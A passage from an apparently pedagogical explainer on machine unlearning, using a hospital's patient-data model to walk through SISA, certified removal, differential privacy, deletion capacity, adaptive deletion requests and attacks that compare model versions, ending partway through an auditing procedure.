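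Exact unlearning produces models with the same distribution as the retrained reference, and certified unlearning comes with a proof that the two distributions are close. Heuristic unlearning has no such proof. In a common heuristic, the developer continues training the finished model on the retain set, hoping that the forget set's influence will fade. The developer may also train the model to make larger errors on the forget set. Gunn (2026), in *How to sketch a learning algorithm*, points out that a developer can apply such methods even to records the model never trained on. A hospital that uses a heuristic method has to rely entirely on tests of the resulting model.

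### Retraining, in whole or in part

Retraining from scratch on the other 9,999 records produces the retrained reference by definition. This is probably the best choice for a small prediction model, because training on 10,000 records takes little compute and patients can understand what the hospital did. It becomes impractical when the model is large or requests come often. The hospital also has to keep the training data, and *Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy* (Huang and Canonne, 2023) warns that keeping it indefinitely invites data breaches. That matters less to a hospital, which keeps most of its records for patient care anyway, than to a company that could otherwise delete them.

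*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) introduced SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training, which reduces the computation needed for exact removal by limiting how much of the model any one record can affect. The hospital could use this method.

1. It divides its patients at random into five shards of 2,000.
2. It trains a separate model on each shard, and the five models exchange no information during training.
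3. It divides each shard into four slices of 500. It trains the shard's model on the first slice, then on the first two, then on the first three, and finally on all four. It saves a copy of the model before adding each slice.
4. To make a prediction for a new patient, it takes a majority vote of the five models or averages their probabilities.
5. When the woman asks for erasure, it finds her shard and slice, goes back to the copy saved just before her slice was added, and repeats the rest of that shard's training without her record.

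The other four models never used her record, so they don't change. If each stage makes the same number of passes, the four stages process 500, 1,000, 1,500 and 2,000 records per pass. If her record is in the last slice, the hospital repeats only the last stage, which is 40% of the shard's training, but if it is in the first slice, the hospital repeats all four stages. On average, it repeats 75% of the shard's training, which is 15% of the computation needed to retrain all five models. Adding slices helps little, because even with very many of them the hospital still repeats about two-thirds of the shard's training on average. Adding shards reduces retraining further, but each model then learns from fewer patients.

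Bourtoule and colleagues measured this trade-off with 20 shards of 50 slices each. On shopping records, SISA handled eight requests 4.63 times as fast as full retraining and lost less than two percentage points of accuracy. On ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 categories, it was only 1.36 times as fast for 39 requests, and accuracy fell by 19 points. Starting from a pretrained model reduced the accuracy loss on such difficult tasks to about two points. The hospital can expect results closer to those for shopping records, although each shard would have only about 40 patients from group B.

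SISA has to be in place before the first deletion request, since a hospital that trained one ordinary model has no shard to retrain. It guarantees that the new model has the same distribution as a sharded model trained without the woman's record, but a sharded model may be less accurate than a single model trained on everyone else's records.

### What certified unlearning promises

The usual definition comes from Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues (2021), in *Remember What You Want to Forget*. Let *A* be the training procedure, *R* the removal procedure, *D* the full training data and *F* the forget set, so that *D* ∖ *F* is the retain set. *R* receives the forget set and the trained model, and it may also use stored information about the data. The pair satisfies (ε, δ)-unlearning if, for every *D*, every *F* up to a chosen size and every set *S* of models,

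Pr[*R*(*F*, *A*(*D*)) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*R*(∅, *A*(*D* ∖ *F*)) ∈ *S*] + δ,

and the same holds with the two probabilities swapped. On the left, the hospital trains with the woman's record and then removes it. On the right, it trains without her record and runs the removal procedure with nothing to remove. The ε here is the unlearning epsilon, which works like the epsilon of DP but compares these two procedures.

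The formula resembles the definition of DP but gives a different guarantee. DP limits what the original model can reveal about each of the 10,000 patients from the day the hospital releases it. The unlearning guarantee applies only to the model the hospital has after a removal. It doesn't limit what the model can reveal about the woman before she asks for her record to be removed, and it doesn't protect patients who never ask.

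DP training satisfies the unlearning definition for one record without any update to the model. If *R* returns the model unchanged, the probability on the left is Pr[*A*(*D*) ∈ *S*], and the one on the right is Pr[*A*(*D* ∖ *F*) ∈ *S*]. The two data sets differ in one record, so the definition of DP gives both inequalities with the same epsilon and delta.

Exact unlearning doesn't guarantee differential privacy, as the hospital's exact total of patient days shows. Recalculating the total from the retain set gives exactly what the hospital would have published without the woman's record, so the unlearning epsilon and delta are both 0. But publishing the exact total isn't differentially private. The total is always 61,240 with her record and never 61,240 without it, so no finite epsilon can bound the ratio of the two probabilities.

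### Updating the model and adding noise

For simple models, the hospital can calculate approximately what parameters retraining without the record would have produced. In logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, the loss forms a bowl over the possible parameter values, and training finds the lowest point. Removing one record changes the bowl slightly, so the lowest point moves a short distance from the old parameters.

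*Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (2019) removes a record by updating the model's parameters with a single Newton step, which uses the slope and curvature of the loss at the old parameters to estimate the minimum of the loss without that record. The estimate would be exact if the loss were quadratic, but in practice it leaves a small error that could reveal something about the removed record. To hide this error, the method adds a random term to the loss during the original training, so whoever trains the model has to prepare before any removal request arrives.

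Suriyakumar and Wilson (2022) analyse a similar update in *Algorithms that Approximate Data Removal*. They show that when one of *n* records is removed, the distance from the original parameters to the retrained ones is proportional to 1/*n*, and that the update reduces it to a multiple of 1/*n*². With 10,000 records, the remaining distance is thousands of times smaller unless the constants are unfavourable, so the noise can be reduced accordingly.

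A Newton step requires inverting the curvature, a table with one entry for every pair of parameters. The work grows with the cube of the number of parameters, from about a million operations for 100 parameters to 10¹⁸ for a million. *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025) finds that when there are many parameters, one Newton step isn't enough to remove even a single record, because the noise needed to hide the error also makes the rest of the model less accurate. Two steps need much less noise.

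*Descent-to-Delete* (2020), by Seth Neel, Aaron Roth and Saeed Sharifi-Malvajerdi, avoids the curvature table. It starts from the trained model, takes ordinary training steps on the retain set, and then adds noise to every parameter. If the parameters are within a distance Δ of the retrained ones, noise with a standard deviation of

Δ × √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε

is enough, which is about 4.8 × Δ for an unlearning epsilon of 1 and a delta of 0.00001. Suppose removing the woman's record moves the lowest point by at most 0.01, and each step halves the remaining distance. Without any steps, the noise would need a standard deviation of 0.048. After ten steps, 0.00005 is enough. The hospital can therefore trade computation for accuracy.

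Removing a record this way can take longer than retraining if the record is very different from the rest, as Allouah, Kazdan and colleagues (2024) show in *The Utility and Complexity of In- and Out-of-Distribution Machine Unlearning*. The outlier may have pulled the original model far from where the update needs to end. They propose training with a method that resists outliers, so that the update starts from a good model whichever records people later ask the hospital to remove. Guo and Cao (2026) found in *A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift* that when requests come mostly from one kind of person, the Newton step becomes a poor approximation and the certificate requires so much noise that accuracy collapses. Both problems could arise with requests from group B.

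### Certificates for neural networks

A neural network's loss has many minima, and retraining may lead to a different one, so nobody can say in general how far the old parameters are from the retrained ones. Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, get around this with two methods that make the starting point almost irrelevant. One of them is an iterative method called model clipping.

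1. The software takes a training step on the retain set.
2. It treats the model's parameters as one long list of numbers and, if the length of that list exceeds a limit *C*, shrinks it to *C*.
3. It adds random noise to every parameter.

After clipping, any two models are at most 2*C* apart, however they started, so the noise can hide the difference between one that learned from the woman's record and one that didn't. If the noise has a standard deviation of *C*, each round of clipping and noise multiplies the delta by about 0.51 at an unlearning epsilon of 1, and 18 rounds bring it below 0.00001. The hospital then continues ordinary training on the retain set without noise. This doesn't weaken the certificate, because both models in the comparison train on the same retain set. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) tested the method with attacks and found no violation of its guarantee.

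Koloskova and colleagues tested their methods on small networks with 4,000 and 20,000 parameters, removing a random tenth of the training data with an unlearning epsilon of 1. On CIFAR-10, retraining took 6 passes through the data to reach 30% accuracy, while model clipping took 3. Reaching 50% took 30 passes with retraining and 24 with model clipping. In a harder test, they started from a network pretrained on public photographs and removed records only from its last layers. Their other method, gradient clipping, reached 60% accuracy on CIFAR-100 in 32 passes, against 34 for retraining. The advantage over retraining shrank at higher accuracy targets, and the researchers say full retraining may be the best option for those with enough computing power. They also expect their approach to be harder to use on models with very many parameters, as DP is.

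In *Rewind-to-Delete* (2024), Siqiao Mu and Diego Klabjan describe how a developer can return to a copy of the model saved earlier in training, continue training it on the retain set, and add noise. The early copy contains less of the woman's influence, and every later step uses only the other patients' data. The proof requires the loss to be smooth, meaning that its slope never changes abruptly, which rules out many common networks. According to Koloskova and colleagues, the noise also grows exponentially with the maximum rate at which the slope can change, and that rate is hard to compute for a modern network.

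### Hiding only what was removed

Many certified methods borrow their noise calculation from DP, which may require far more noise than unlearning does. *Less Noise, Same Certificate* (Heinzler, Malihi and Sanyal, 2026) explains that DP must hide the difference between any two data sets that differ in one record, while unlearning always compares two results for the same retain set. The noise for unlearning therefore only has to cover the largest change that adding a record to that retain set could cause, which the paper calls the retain sensitivity.

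Suppose the hospital publishes the median length of stay, and stays can last up to 365 days. Differential privacy requires it to consider the worst possible data set. If 5,000 patients left the same day and 4,999 stayed for a year, the median would be 0 days, and adding one more year-long stay would raise it to 182.5. At an epsilon of 1 and a delta of 0.00001, the noise would need a standard deviation of about 880 days, so the published median would be useless.

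For unlearning, the hospital considers the 9,999 patients who remain. Suppose their median is 8.0 days, and the neighbouring values in the sorted list are 7.9 and 8.2. Whatever the removed record contained, it moved the median by at most 0.1 days, half the gap between 8.0 and 8.2. Noise with a standard deviation of about half a day is therefore enough for the same epsilon and delta.

This smaller noise protects the patient who left, but it doesn't satisfy DP, because its size depends on the patients who stay and can reveal something about them. Suppose the values around the median were 5, 8 and 11 days, and the 8 belonged to one retained patient. Removing his record would leave the median at 8 but raise the retain sensitivity from 1.5 days to 3, doubling the noise. The chance of publishing a figure of 40 days or more would then rise from about 0.0005% to 1.4%, a far larger change than an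 epsilon of 1 allows.

Heinzler and colleagues compared worst-case noise with noise based on the retain set in tests on handwritten digits, using the same unlearning epsilon for both. With weak regularisation (a penalty on large parameters), worst-case noise often reduced a classifier to near-random guessing, while noise based on the retain set kept its performance close to that of a fully retrained model. The hospital needs the whole retain set to calculate the second kind of noise. For the median, it can find the answer from a sorted list, but Heinzler and colleagues leave open how to calculate the noise efficiently for large models.

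### How many records can leave

Sekhari and colleagues proposed measuring an unlearning method by its deletion capacity. This is the largest number of records it can remove, for a fixed unlearning epsilon and delta, while keeping the model's expected loss on new data within a chosen tolerance α of the best possible loss. Their theorems about deletion capacity assume convex (bowl-shaped) losses.

For DP models that stay unchanged, Sekhari and colleagues proved a capacity that grows with *n*/√*d*, where *d* is the number of parameters. Huang and Canonne then proved that this is the best possible for any method that stores nothing about the training data except the model. Up to a constant, the capacity is

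*n* × ε × α / √(*d* × log(1/δ))

for convex losses in general. If the bowl also curves upwards everywhere by at least a minimum amount, √α replaces α, which allows more deletions because α is small.

A method that also uses stored information about the data can remove more records. Suriyakumar and Wilson cite Sekhari and colleagues' result that such a method can remove at least a number proportional to *n*/*d*^(1/4). The table applies these rates to the hospital's 10,000 records. It leaves out the constants and the effect of epsilon, delta and α, so the figures show only how capacity changes with the size of the model.

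| Parameters | DP model left unchanged, *n*/√*d* | Update with stored information, *n*/*d*^(1/4) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 3,162 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 10 | 316 |
| 1 billion | 0.3 | 56 |

Allouah and colleagues later showed that the number of records a method can remove need not depend on model size. If the forget set resembles the rest of the data and the loss has a single lowest point, training again from the old model and adding noise can remove a fixed share of the records. No method can do fundamentally better, because Sekhari and colleagues had already shown that with an unlearning epsilon of 1, a method can remove at most a fixed share of the records. For very unusual records, the guarantee can fail after a single removal.

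As models grow, the number of deletion requests that can be met by leaving a DP model unchanged falls, but it need not fall for an update that can use the retained data. These theorems don't apply to neural networks such as VaultGemma, which has a billion parameters, yet its epsilon of 2 already covers the removal of one sequence.

### The dispute over leaving a DP model unchanged

If the hospital trained its model with an epsilon of 1, the short proof above gives the woman an unlearning epsilon of 1 as soon as she asks. Guo and Cao call certified unlearning "trivial" for a DP model. The hospital doesn't need the training data, and it doesn't release a second model that outsiders could compare with the first. Heinzler and colleagues add that the guarantee may be stronger. If the retain sensitivity is a tenth of the worst case used to set the noise, the unlearning epsilon for one record falls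 from 1 to 0.1.

Bourtoule and colleagues reject this approach because, they argue, forgetting means a record has no influence at all, whereas DP only keeps the influence small. Removing that influence completely would take an epsilon of 0, and a model trained that way learns nothing from anyone's data. The critics are also right that the hospital has deleted nothing from the model, which still has exactly the parameters that the woman's record helped to produce.

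The proof and the objection are both correct because they concern different standards. Bourtoule and colleagues ask for exact unlearning, and they raise the same objection to certified removal by a Newton step, which also leaves a small trace hidden by noise. Someone who accepts a certified update with an unlearning epsilon of 1 has no mathematical reason to reject an unchanged DP model with the same epsilon and reference.

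In practice, an update lets the hospital respond to a request by doing more computation to reach a smaller unlearning epsilon, whereas a DP model's epsilon is already fixed by training. If that epsilon was 8, the proof still holds, but the bound is too weak to be much evidence of forgetting. Because of group privacy, the guarantee also weakens with each further request. Even at a small epsilon, the hospital still has to delete the woman's record from its files and leave it out of the next training run. It can truthfully tell her that it limited her record's influence before she asked.

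### What a certificate depends on

An unlearning certificate compares the new model with the result of a reference procedure, so its usefulness depends on the choice of reference. Koloskova and colleagues' general definition requires only that some procedure without access to the forget set gives nearly the same results. A removal procedure that ignores its inputs and sets every parameter to zero has an unlearning epsilon of 0, because it produces the same model with or without the person's record. Allouah and colleagues point out that such a procedure can also handle any number of requests in almost no time. A certificate is therefore useful only together with the accuracy of the resulting model.

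Under the definition of Sekhari and colleagues, a removal certificate compares the updated model with a reference model that was trained without the record and then put through the same removal procedure. If the procedure adds a lot of noise, the reference is just as noisy, so the certificate doesn't show that the updated model is close to what ordinary retraining would have produced. A buyer should ask the supplier whether the reference is ordinary retraining or retraining followed by the removal procedure.

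Koloskova and colleagues' certificate holds whatever algorithm trained the original model, which they present as an advantage. Gunn proved that a certificate this general prevents the removal procedure from making real use of the trained model. The proof uses an imaginary training algorithm that returns a blank model if the data contain one particular record and otherwise behaves normally.

1. Suppose the data contain the trap record, and the hospital asks the procedure to remove both the woman's record and the trap. The procedure receives a blank model. Its result must be close to the reference for the other 9,999 patients.
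2. Now suppose the data don't contain the trap, and the hospital asks the procedure to remove only the woman's record. It receives a properly trained model. Its result must be close to the same reference, because the retain set is the same.
3. Two results that are both close to the same reference are close to each other. The procedure therefore gives nearly the same result from a blank model as from the trained one.

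Gunn concludes that such methods amount to "re-training in disguise". With an unlearning epsilon of 1, the two comparisons together allow a factor of at most e², or 7.4. A procedure that misses its target accuracy in 1% of runs from the trained model would therefore miss it in at most about 7% of runs from a blank one. This is hard to reconcile with how Koloskova and colleagues explain their savings. Accuracy fell almost to zero during the noisy phase and recovered within about one pass, which they took as a sign that useful information from the original model had survived. If the certificate is correct, most of the saving must come from something else, perhaps a better starting point for the training that follows. Running the same procedure from a blank model would show whether it does.

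Gunn's result doesn't apply to certificates that make assumptions about training. The Newton step, *Descent-to-Delete* and *Rewind-to-Delete* can benefit from the old model because their proofs rely on the shape of the loss or how the developer trained the model. The hospital has to check that its training meets those assumptions, since the guarantee fails without them.

Gunn also proposes a method that computes, during training, compact summaries of how the result would change if some records counted for less. It can later combine them to predict the output of a model trained without a given record. Gunn demonstrated it on a tiny language model trained on names, using 500 summaries, each of which takes at least as much work as a training run. A hospital that expects 40 removal requests would do less work by retraining 40 times. Gunn cautions that such predictions don't by themselves solve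 the privacy problem.

Certificates also may not cover decisions that developers made with the data before the final training run. Developers usually choose settings, such as the strength of regularisation, by training on part of the data and measuring the error on the rest. Suriyakumar and Wilson proved that the certified methods known in 2022 fail when the deleted records were included in this search. Without the woman's record, the hospital might have chosen a different setting, and updating the parameters doesn't correct that choice. Full retraining has the same gap if the hospital reuses the old settings. The hospital should therefore repeat the search on the retain set, or choose its settings from the start on data that contain none of its patients.

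## Many requests, and observers who see the model before and after

If the hospital trained its model with an epsilon of 1, it could leave the model unchanged after the first request and still have an unlearning epsilon of 1. If 39 more patients from group B then ask for erasure, the retrained reference becomes a model trained on the remaining 9,960 patients, and the general group privacy formula gives the unchanged model an epsilon of 40 relative to it. An outcome could then be up to e^40 times as likely as under retraining, an 18-digit factor that is too large for the guarantee to be useful.

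Each of the 40 is still protected individually, since removing her record alone changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most 2.7, apart from the small delta. But the hospital can't tell them that its model is close to one that never used any of their records.

### When to retrain

To keep epsilon at 1 for all 40 together, the hospital would have to train with an epsilon of 0.025 per record. It would also need a delta about 106 times smaller, because the formula multiplies the delta for one record by that factor. At an epsilon of 0.025, the noise in a simple count has a standard deviation of 57, which is an error of 28 percentage points in a complication rate among the 200 patients of group B.

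The alternative is to retrain from time to time. Suppose the hospital accepts a joint epsilon of up to 1. When the next request would take the total above 1, the hospital removes the data of everybody who has asked so far, retrains with the same epsilon, and starts the count again from zero.

| Epsilon per record | Requests the unchanged model can absorb | Retraining runs over 40 requests | Total epsilon for a patient who stays | Noise in a rate for group B |
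|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 20 | 21 | 0.7 points |
| 0.25 | 4 | 8 | 2.25 | 2.8 points |
| 0.1 | 10 | 3 | 0.4 | 7 points |
| 0.025 | 40 | 0 | 0.025 | 28 points |

The fourth column adds up the epsilons of all the versions that used a remaining patient's record. Retraining helps the patients who leave but weakens the guarantee for those who stay, because each private training run uses their records again. With an epsilon of 1, an outsider who kept every version would have 21 models to learn from. Exact accounting for DP-SGD would give lower totals than these simple sums, but the pattern would be the same.

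A hospital that already has a model with an epsilon of 1 therefore has to retrain at the second request. A hospital that expects 40 requests should choose a smaller epsilon before training. An epsilon of about 0.1 would be reasonable here if the model is still accurate enough, since three more training runs on 10,000 records cost little.

### People who decide after seeing the model

The table assumes that the 40 patients would have asked for erasure whatever model the hospital had published. In practice, people may ask because of what the model reveals. If security researchers show that the model exposes patients from group B, more of those patients will want their data erased. Gupta, Jung and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Machine Unlearning*, call such requests adaptive and show that they break the guarantee of SISA, the method that trains separate models on random shards of the data.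 Their example follows, with numbers added for illustration.

1. The data contain 3,000 different records, each in two copies. The developer divides the 6,000 entries at random among three shards.
2. Each shard's model is a lookup table. It gives the right answer for any record in its shard and no answer for the rest. The three models vote, and the ensemble is right only if at least two of them give the right answer.
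3. For about 2,000 records, the two copies land in different shards, so the ensemble is right. For the other 1,000, both copies land in the same shard, and the ensemble is wrong.
4. Everyone whose record the ensemble gets right asks for erasure. The developer deletes those records and retrains the shards that held them, but doesn't divide the data again.
5. The ensemble is now wrong about all 1,000 remaining records. Retraining from scratch would divide them afresh and get about 667 right.

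SISA is supposed to produce the same distribution of models as retraining, but here the two results rarely match. The proof of this guarantee assumes that the requests contain no information about how the developer divided the data, whereas these requests depended only on that division.

Gupta and colleagues also attacked SISA ensembles of image classifiers whose individual models were public. They guessed that each record belonged to the shard whose model was most confident about it, and deleted the records they had assigned to half of the shards. Then they checked whether the models for those shards had become less accurate than the others. After full retraining, this would happen half the time, because the division into shards is random. With SISA, the frequency differed from one half, which refuted the guarantee.

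Their repair uses DP to protect the random division into shards rather than the patients' records. The developer draws each shard independently and adds noise to the vote before publishing a prediction. The published predictions then reveal little about which record is in which shard, and by the post-processing property, the same is true of any requests people make after seeing them. The requests are therefore almost independent of the division, and SISA's guarantee holds again with a somewhat larger unlearning epsilon.

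Each prediction uses up some of the privacy budget, and when it runs out, the developer has to retrain everything with new shards. With a total epsilon of 0.5, a delta of 0.00001 and an epsilon of 0.01 per prediction, Gupta and colleagues' formula allows only 27 predictions between full retraining runs. They concede that their theorems won't give useful guarantees in most realistic settings. In the experiments, modest noise during training defeated their attack with a modest loss of accuracy, but this result covers only one attack. For a small prediction model, the hospital can avoid the problem by retraining from scratch with new random numbers drawn after the requests arrive.

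### Why a certificate may not amount to deletion

Even perfect retraining can reveal a deleted record if other people's requests depended on it. Chourasia and Shah (2022), in *Forget Unlearning*, give an example in which the model is the sum of three records: −2, 2 and a third that is either −1 or 1. If the published sum is negative, everyone with a negative number asks to be deleted, and otherwise everyone with a positive number does. The sum therefore goes from −1 to 2 if the third record was −1, and from 1 to −2 if it was 1. The third record is deleted in both cases, and the new sum is exactly what retraining would give, but an observer who knows how people react can work out the deleted record from the new sum alone.

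Something similar could happen at the hospital. Suppose an attack on the model identifies the woman, and many others from group B leave in response. Someone who knows why they left, and later notices that the new model represents group B poorly, can infer that she belonged to that group.

Their other objection is to methods that store partial calculations to speed up later removals. The usual definition limits what each published model reveals, but not what the developer stores privately. Chourasia and Shah construct a method that meets the definition at every release, yet lets someone who sees enough later releases recover the whole deleted record. The developer's stored data still contain the record, and each release leaks a little more of it, just as averaging many noisy counts reveals the true one. They conclude that no method with such hidden storage can be trusted. Their proof doesn't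 go that far, because it shows that such a method can leak, not that any particular one does. SISA, for example, deletes the record from its stored shards.

They propose a stricter definition with two requirements. The removal procedure may not depend on any hidden data, so everything it carries forward must be in the published model. The new model must also be close to some random outcome that depends neither on the deleted record nor on requests influenced by it. This outcome need not be a retrained model. They measure closeness by Rényi divergence, a measure related to ε that averages the likelihood ratio, giving large ratios extra weight. In the strictest version, an ε of 0.1 means that an attacker's true positive rate can exceed the false positive rate by at most about 0.105, even if the attacker sees every later model.

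Under this definition, adaptive requests add a cost. If a method has a deletion bound of ε₁ against requests fixed in advance, and is also private with a bound of ε₂ for the people who stay, its bound against adaptive requests is

ε₁ + *p* × ε₂,

where *p* is the number of earlier releases that the people making requests have seen. With both bounds at 0.1 and four earlier releases, the total is 0.5. Chourasia and Shah also prove that some privacy for the remaining records is necessary. If outsiders can detect who is in the model, their requests can carry information about a deleted person into the data that remain.

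Their own method continues training the old model on the remaining records and adds noise at every step. For bowl-shaped losses, the number of steps needed to meet the deletion bound depends on the ratio of ε₂ to ε₁ and on the shape of the loss, but not on how many records are deleted. Restoring accuracy takes longer when many records are deleted.

### Comparing two versions of the model

Chourasia and Shah exclude attackers who saved the old model and compare it with the new one. They argue that the right to be forgotten doesn't cover information published before the request. This is a defensible definition of deletion, but it leaves out a harm the hospital can cause by releasing the new model.

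Linear regression shows how much two versions of a model can reveal. Suppose the hospital predicts length of stay from a constant, which is 1 for every patient, and facts such as age. After the hospital removes the woman's record and retrains the model, an outsider with both versions can do the following.

1. Subtract the old parameters from the new ones.
2. Multiply the difference by a table that contains, for each pair of facts, the sum of their products over the remaining patients. The result is the woman's own list of facts, with every entry multiplied by minus the old model's error on her (her actual stay minus the prediction).
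3. Divide the list by its first entry. Her constant was 1, so this removes the error and leaves her facts.

If the entry for the constant is −12 and the entry for age is −744, she was 62 and stayed 12 days longer than the old model predicted. The outsider doesn't have the exact table but can estimate it from similar patients. In *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning*, Bertran, Tang and colleagues (2024) reconstruct deleted records from linear regression models almost perfectly, and extend the attack to other losses and model types, on both tables and images. Simple models are usually less vulnerable to membership inference, but their simplicity doesn't protect them from this attack.

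*When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack on classifiers that uses only their predictions. The attacker trains a reference model on similar data, then deletes one record at a time and retrains. The attacker collects the predictions before and after retraining, both for each deleted record and for records that were never in the data. A second classifier learns from these pairs of predictions to distinguish the two groups. The attacker then applies it to the predictions of the target's old and new models.

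| Data and model | AUC with the old model only | AUC with both models |
|---|---|---|
| Insta-NY (table), logistic regression | 0.490 | 0.983 |
| Adult (table), decision tree | 0.497 | 0.882 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs), DenseNet network | 0.630 | 0.881 |
| Adult (table), small neural network | 0.503 | 0.506 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits), small network | 0.496 | 0.511 |

Without the second model, an attacker would have done no better than guessing on the two tables. The attack failed on some networks, perhaps because randomness in training hid the effect of one record. The researchers didn't report true positive rates at low false positive rates, so an attacker may be able to identify fewer people with confidence than the AUCs suggest.

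Gao, Garg and colleagues (2022), in *Deletion Inference, Reconstruction, and Compliance in Machine (Un)Learning*, tested a simple attack. They showed the attacker two training records, then deleted one and retrained the model from scratch. The attacker picked the record whose loss had risen more. On data from 442 diabetes patients, this was right 99.8% of the time for linear regression and 72.2% for a small neural network, compared with 50% for guessing. Picking the record whose prediction had changed more was almost as accurate and didn't require knowing the patients' outcomes.

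When the loss counts wrong answers, the expected rise in loss on a deleted record equals its memorisation score. A patient from group B with a high score is therefore especially easy to spot after her record is deleted.

Gao and colleagues also reconstructed deleted records that the attacker had never seen. One model classified handwritten symbols by language, giving each new symbol the language of the most similar one in its data. The attacker sent it test images before and after the deletion, kept those the model now classified differently, and took the majority value of each pixel. This produced a recognisable copy of 40 of 100 deleted images, while the same method with only one of the two versions of the model produced nothing meaningful. For simple language models that predict each word from the one or two before it, the attacker looked for word sequences whose probability fell and joined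 them into the deleted sentence.

### Defences against comparison

Chen and colleagues tried four defences on logistic regression with the Insta-NY data, where one version of their attack had an AUC of 0.976. Publishing only the highest of the model's probabilities barely reduced the AUC, to 0.947. Publishing only the predicted category reduced it to 0.546, though they warn that other attacks can largely recover the probabilities from repeated queries. Temperature scaling, which makes the model's probabilities less extreme, reduced it to 0.635. Training both versions of the model with DP reduced it to 0.519 at an epsilon of 4.64 and to about 0.5 at an epsilon of 0.7.

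The attack's failure at an epsilon of 4.64 doesn't guarantee protection, because that epsilon still allows an attacker to be right about 99% of the time. But a small epsilon does protect against comparisons of the old and new models. The new model doesn't use the woman's record, so it would be equally likely to come out as it did if she had never been a patient. Only the old model's epsilon counts towards her total, provided that her record didn't influence who else asked to leave. Gao and colleagues likewise conclude that DP with strong parameters prevents all their attacks, but reduces accuracy and requires more computation.

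Removing several people at once also weakens the attack. When Chen and colleagues deleted 10 of 5,000 records together, the attack's AUC fell from 0.972 to 0.842. SISA weakened it too, because each record affects only one of the models that contribute to a prediction. A hospital without DP should therefore avoid publishing a new version for each request. It could also include new patients in the same update, although adding records weakened the attack only slightly. A hospital with a DP model can avoid the before-and-after comparison by leaving the model unchanged, as long as the joint epsilon remains small.

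### The patients who stay

Removing one patient's record also affects the patients who remain. If the most unusual patient in group B leaves, the next most unusual may stand out more. Carlini and others called this the privacy onion effect in 2022. According to Cianfarani and Cohen's summary in *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* (2026), Carlini and others removed the records most vulnerable to membership inference and found that other records became more vulnerable. The hospital therefore can't make its model safe by deleting the records of the patients LiRA ranks highest.

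Comparing versions exposes the remaining patients much less than the one who left. In tests by Chen and colleagues, the AUC for remaining records was higher than with the old model alone but stayed below 0.6.

The remaining patients may also lose a guarantee they already had. In *Auditing Approximate Machine Unlearning for Differentially Private Models*, Gu, He and Chen (2025) trained image classifiers with DP and then applied three heuristic unlearning methods. They estimated each record's exposure by training 500 models on random halves of the data and attacking all of them. To reduce the computation, they replaced LiRA's hundreds of reference models with two and tested each on 100 altered copies of the picture. This took about half an hour of computing per record instead of almost five hours, with a similar AUC.

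In the DP models, every removed record became less exposed. But some retained records became so exposed that the attack's ratio of true to false positives exceeded what the promised epsilon allows. This happened with all three methods at an epsilon of 2, and more often when the researchers removed the most exposed records than when they removed the least exposed ones.

The result is consistent with the theory, because an unlearning method that uses the records again needs a DP guarantee of its own. The number of violations is less certain, because Gu and colleagues took the highest ratio for each record from about 250 models trained with it and 250 without it. With so few models, some records will exceed the limit by chance. But chance doesn't easily explain why removing the most exposed records caused more violations. A hospital that has promised its patients a particular epsilon should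 retrain with DP or use a removal method that keeps the DP guarantee, and add the new epsilon to the old one for everyone whose records remain.

### Requests that are meant to do damage

Most tests of unlearning delete records at random, but real requests may come from people who want to weaken the model. Cianfarani and Cohen ask how much damage such people can do if they react to each new version of the model (adaptive requests) or coordinate with knowledge of the whole data set (collective requests).

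They first study an idealised model that memorises the answer for each subgroup in its data and guesses for any subgroup it has never seen. Deleting records does no harm until the last record of a subgroup is gone. Suppose there are two subgroups, each expected to have 5,000 records, and people may delete 5,000 in total. Each subgroup has about an even chance of being small enough to delete completely. People who coordinate know which is smaller, so they succeed about three times in four, failing only when both are too large. People acting alone have to guess and succeed half the time. Coordination increases the expected damage by half. For people acting alone, reacting to new versions of the model added about 6% in the best example the researchers found.

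They then trained image classifiers on 25,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, deleted 9,000 of them in batches and retrained after each batch. They deleted the pictures with the highest estimated Shapley values first. A picture's Shapley value is its average contribution to the model's accuracy over many subsets of the data.

| Order of deletion | Accuracy after 9,000 deletions |
|---|---|
| Random | 83.2% |
| By value, calculated once | 81.6% |
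| By value, recalculated after each batch | 62.7% |

Coordination alone did little more damage than random deletion, but coordinating and reacting to each update cut accuracy by about 20 more points. Reacting helped despite the paper's theorem that people who know all the data gain nothing from it when the developer retrains from scratch, because the theorem concerns people who can plan the best possible deletions from the start. The deletions here were chosen using Shapley values, which are only a rule of thumb, and recalculating them corrects the plan as the data shrink.

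The damage also depended on the removal method. With SCRUB, a heuristic that trains the model to match the original model's outputs except on the forget set, accuracy fell only slightly or not at all. This doesn't show that SCRUB is safer than retraining, because a method that barely changes the model may also have forgotten less.

The hospital is unlikely to face an attack on this scale. The deletions removed 36% of the data, while 40 patients make up 0.4% of the hospital's. Whoever planned the deletions also had to know every record. Cianfarani and Cohen call their results, which come from one data set and one type of network, a proof of concept. The idealised model is closer to the hospital's situation, because a few requests can remove every patient with a rare combination of illness and background, and such combinations are more common in a group of 200. The researchers didn't test whether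 a developer could repair the damage by adding similar new records. A hospital that keeps treating patients from group B may be able to add such records if the new patients agree to the use of their data.

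## Testing a claim that a model has forgotten

Suppose the hospital trained its model without DP and paid a supplier to remove the 40 patients from group B with a heuristic method. The supplier reports that a membership inference attack on the 40 records does no better than guessing. One attack on one model can't show whether the new model behaves on those records as the retrained reference would, so the hospital still has to find that out.

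### Comparing each record with the reference

*Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) adapts LiRA for this purpose by comparing models trained on a record and then made to unlearn it with models that never used it. The hospital could apply this comparison to its 40 patients as follows.

1. It fixes the reference in writing before anyone sees a result. Here the reference is ordinary retraining on the other 9,960 patients, with the original settings.
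2. It trains 100 models on the retain set, each with different random numbers.
3. It trains another 100 models on all 10,000 records and applies the supplier's method to each, to remove the 40 patients.
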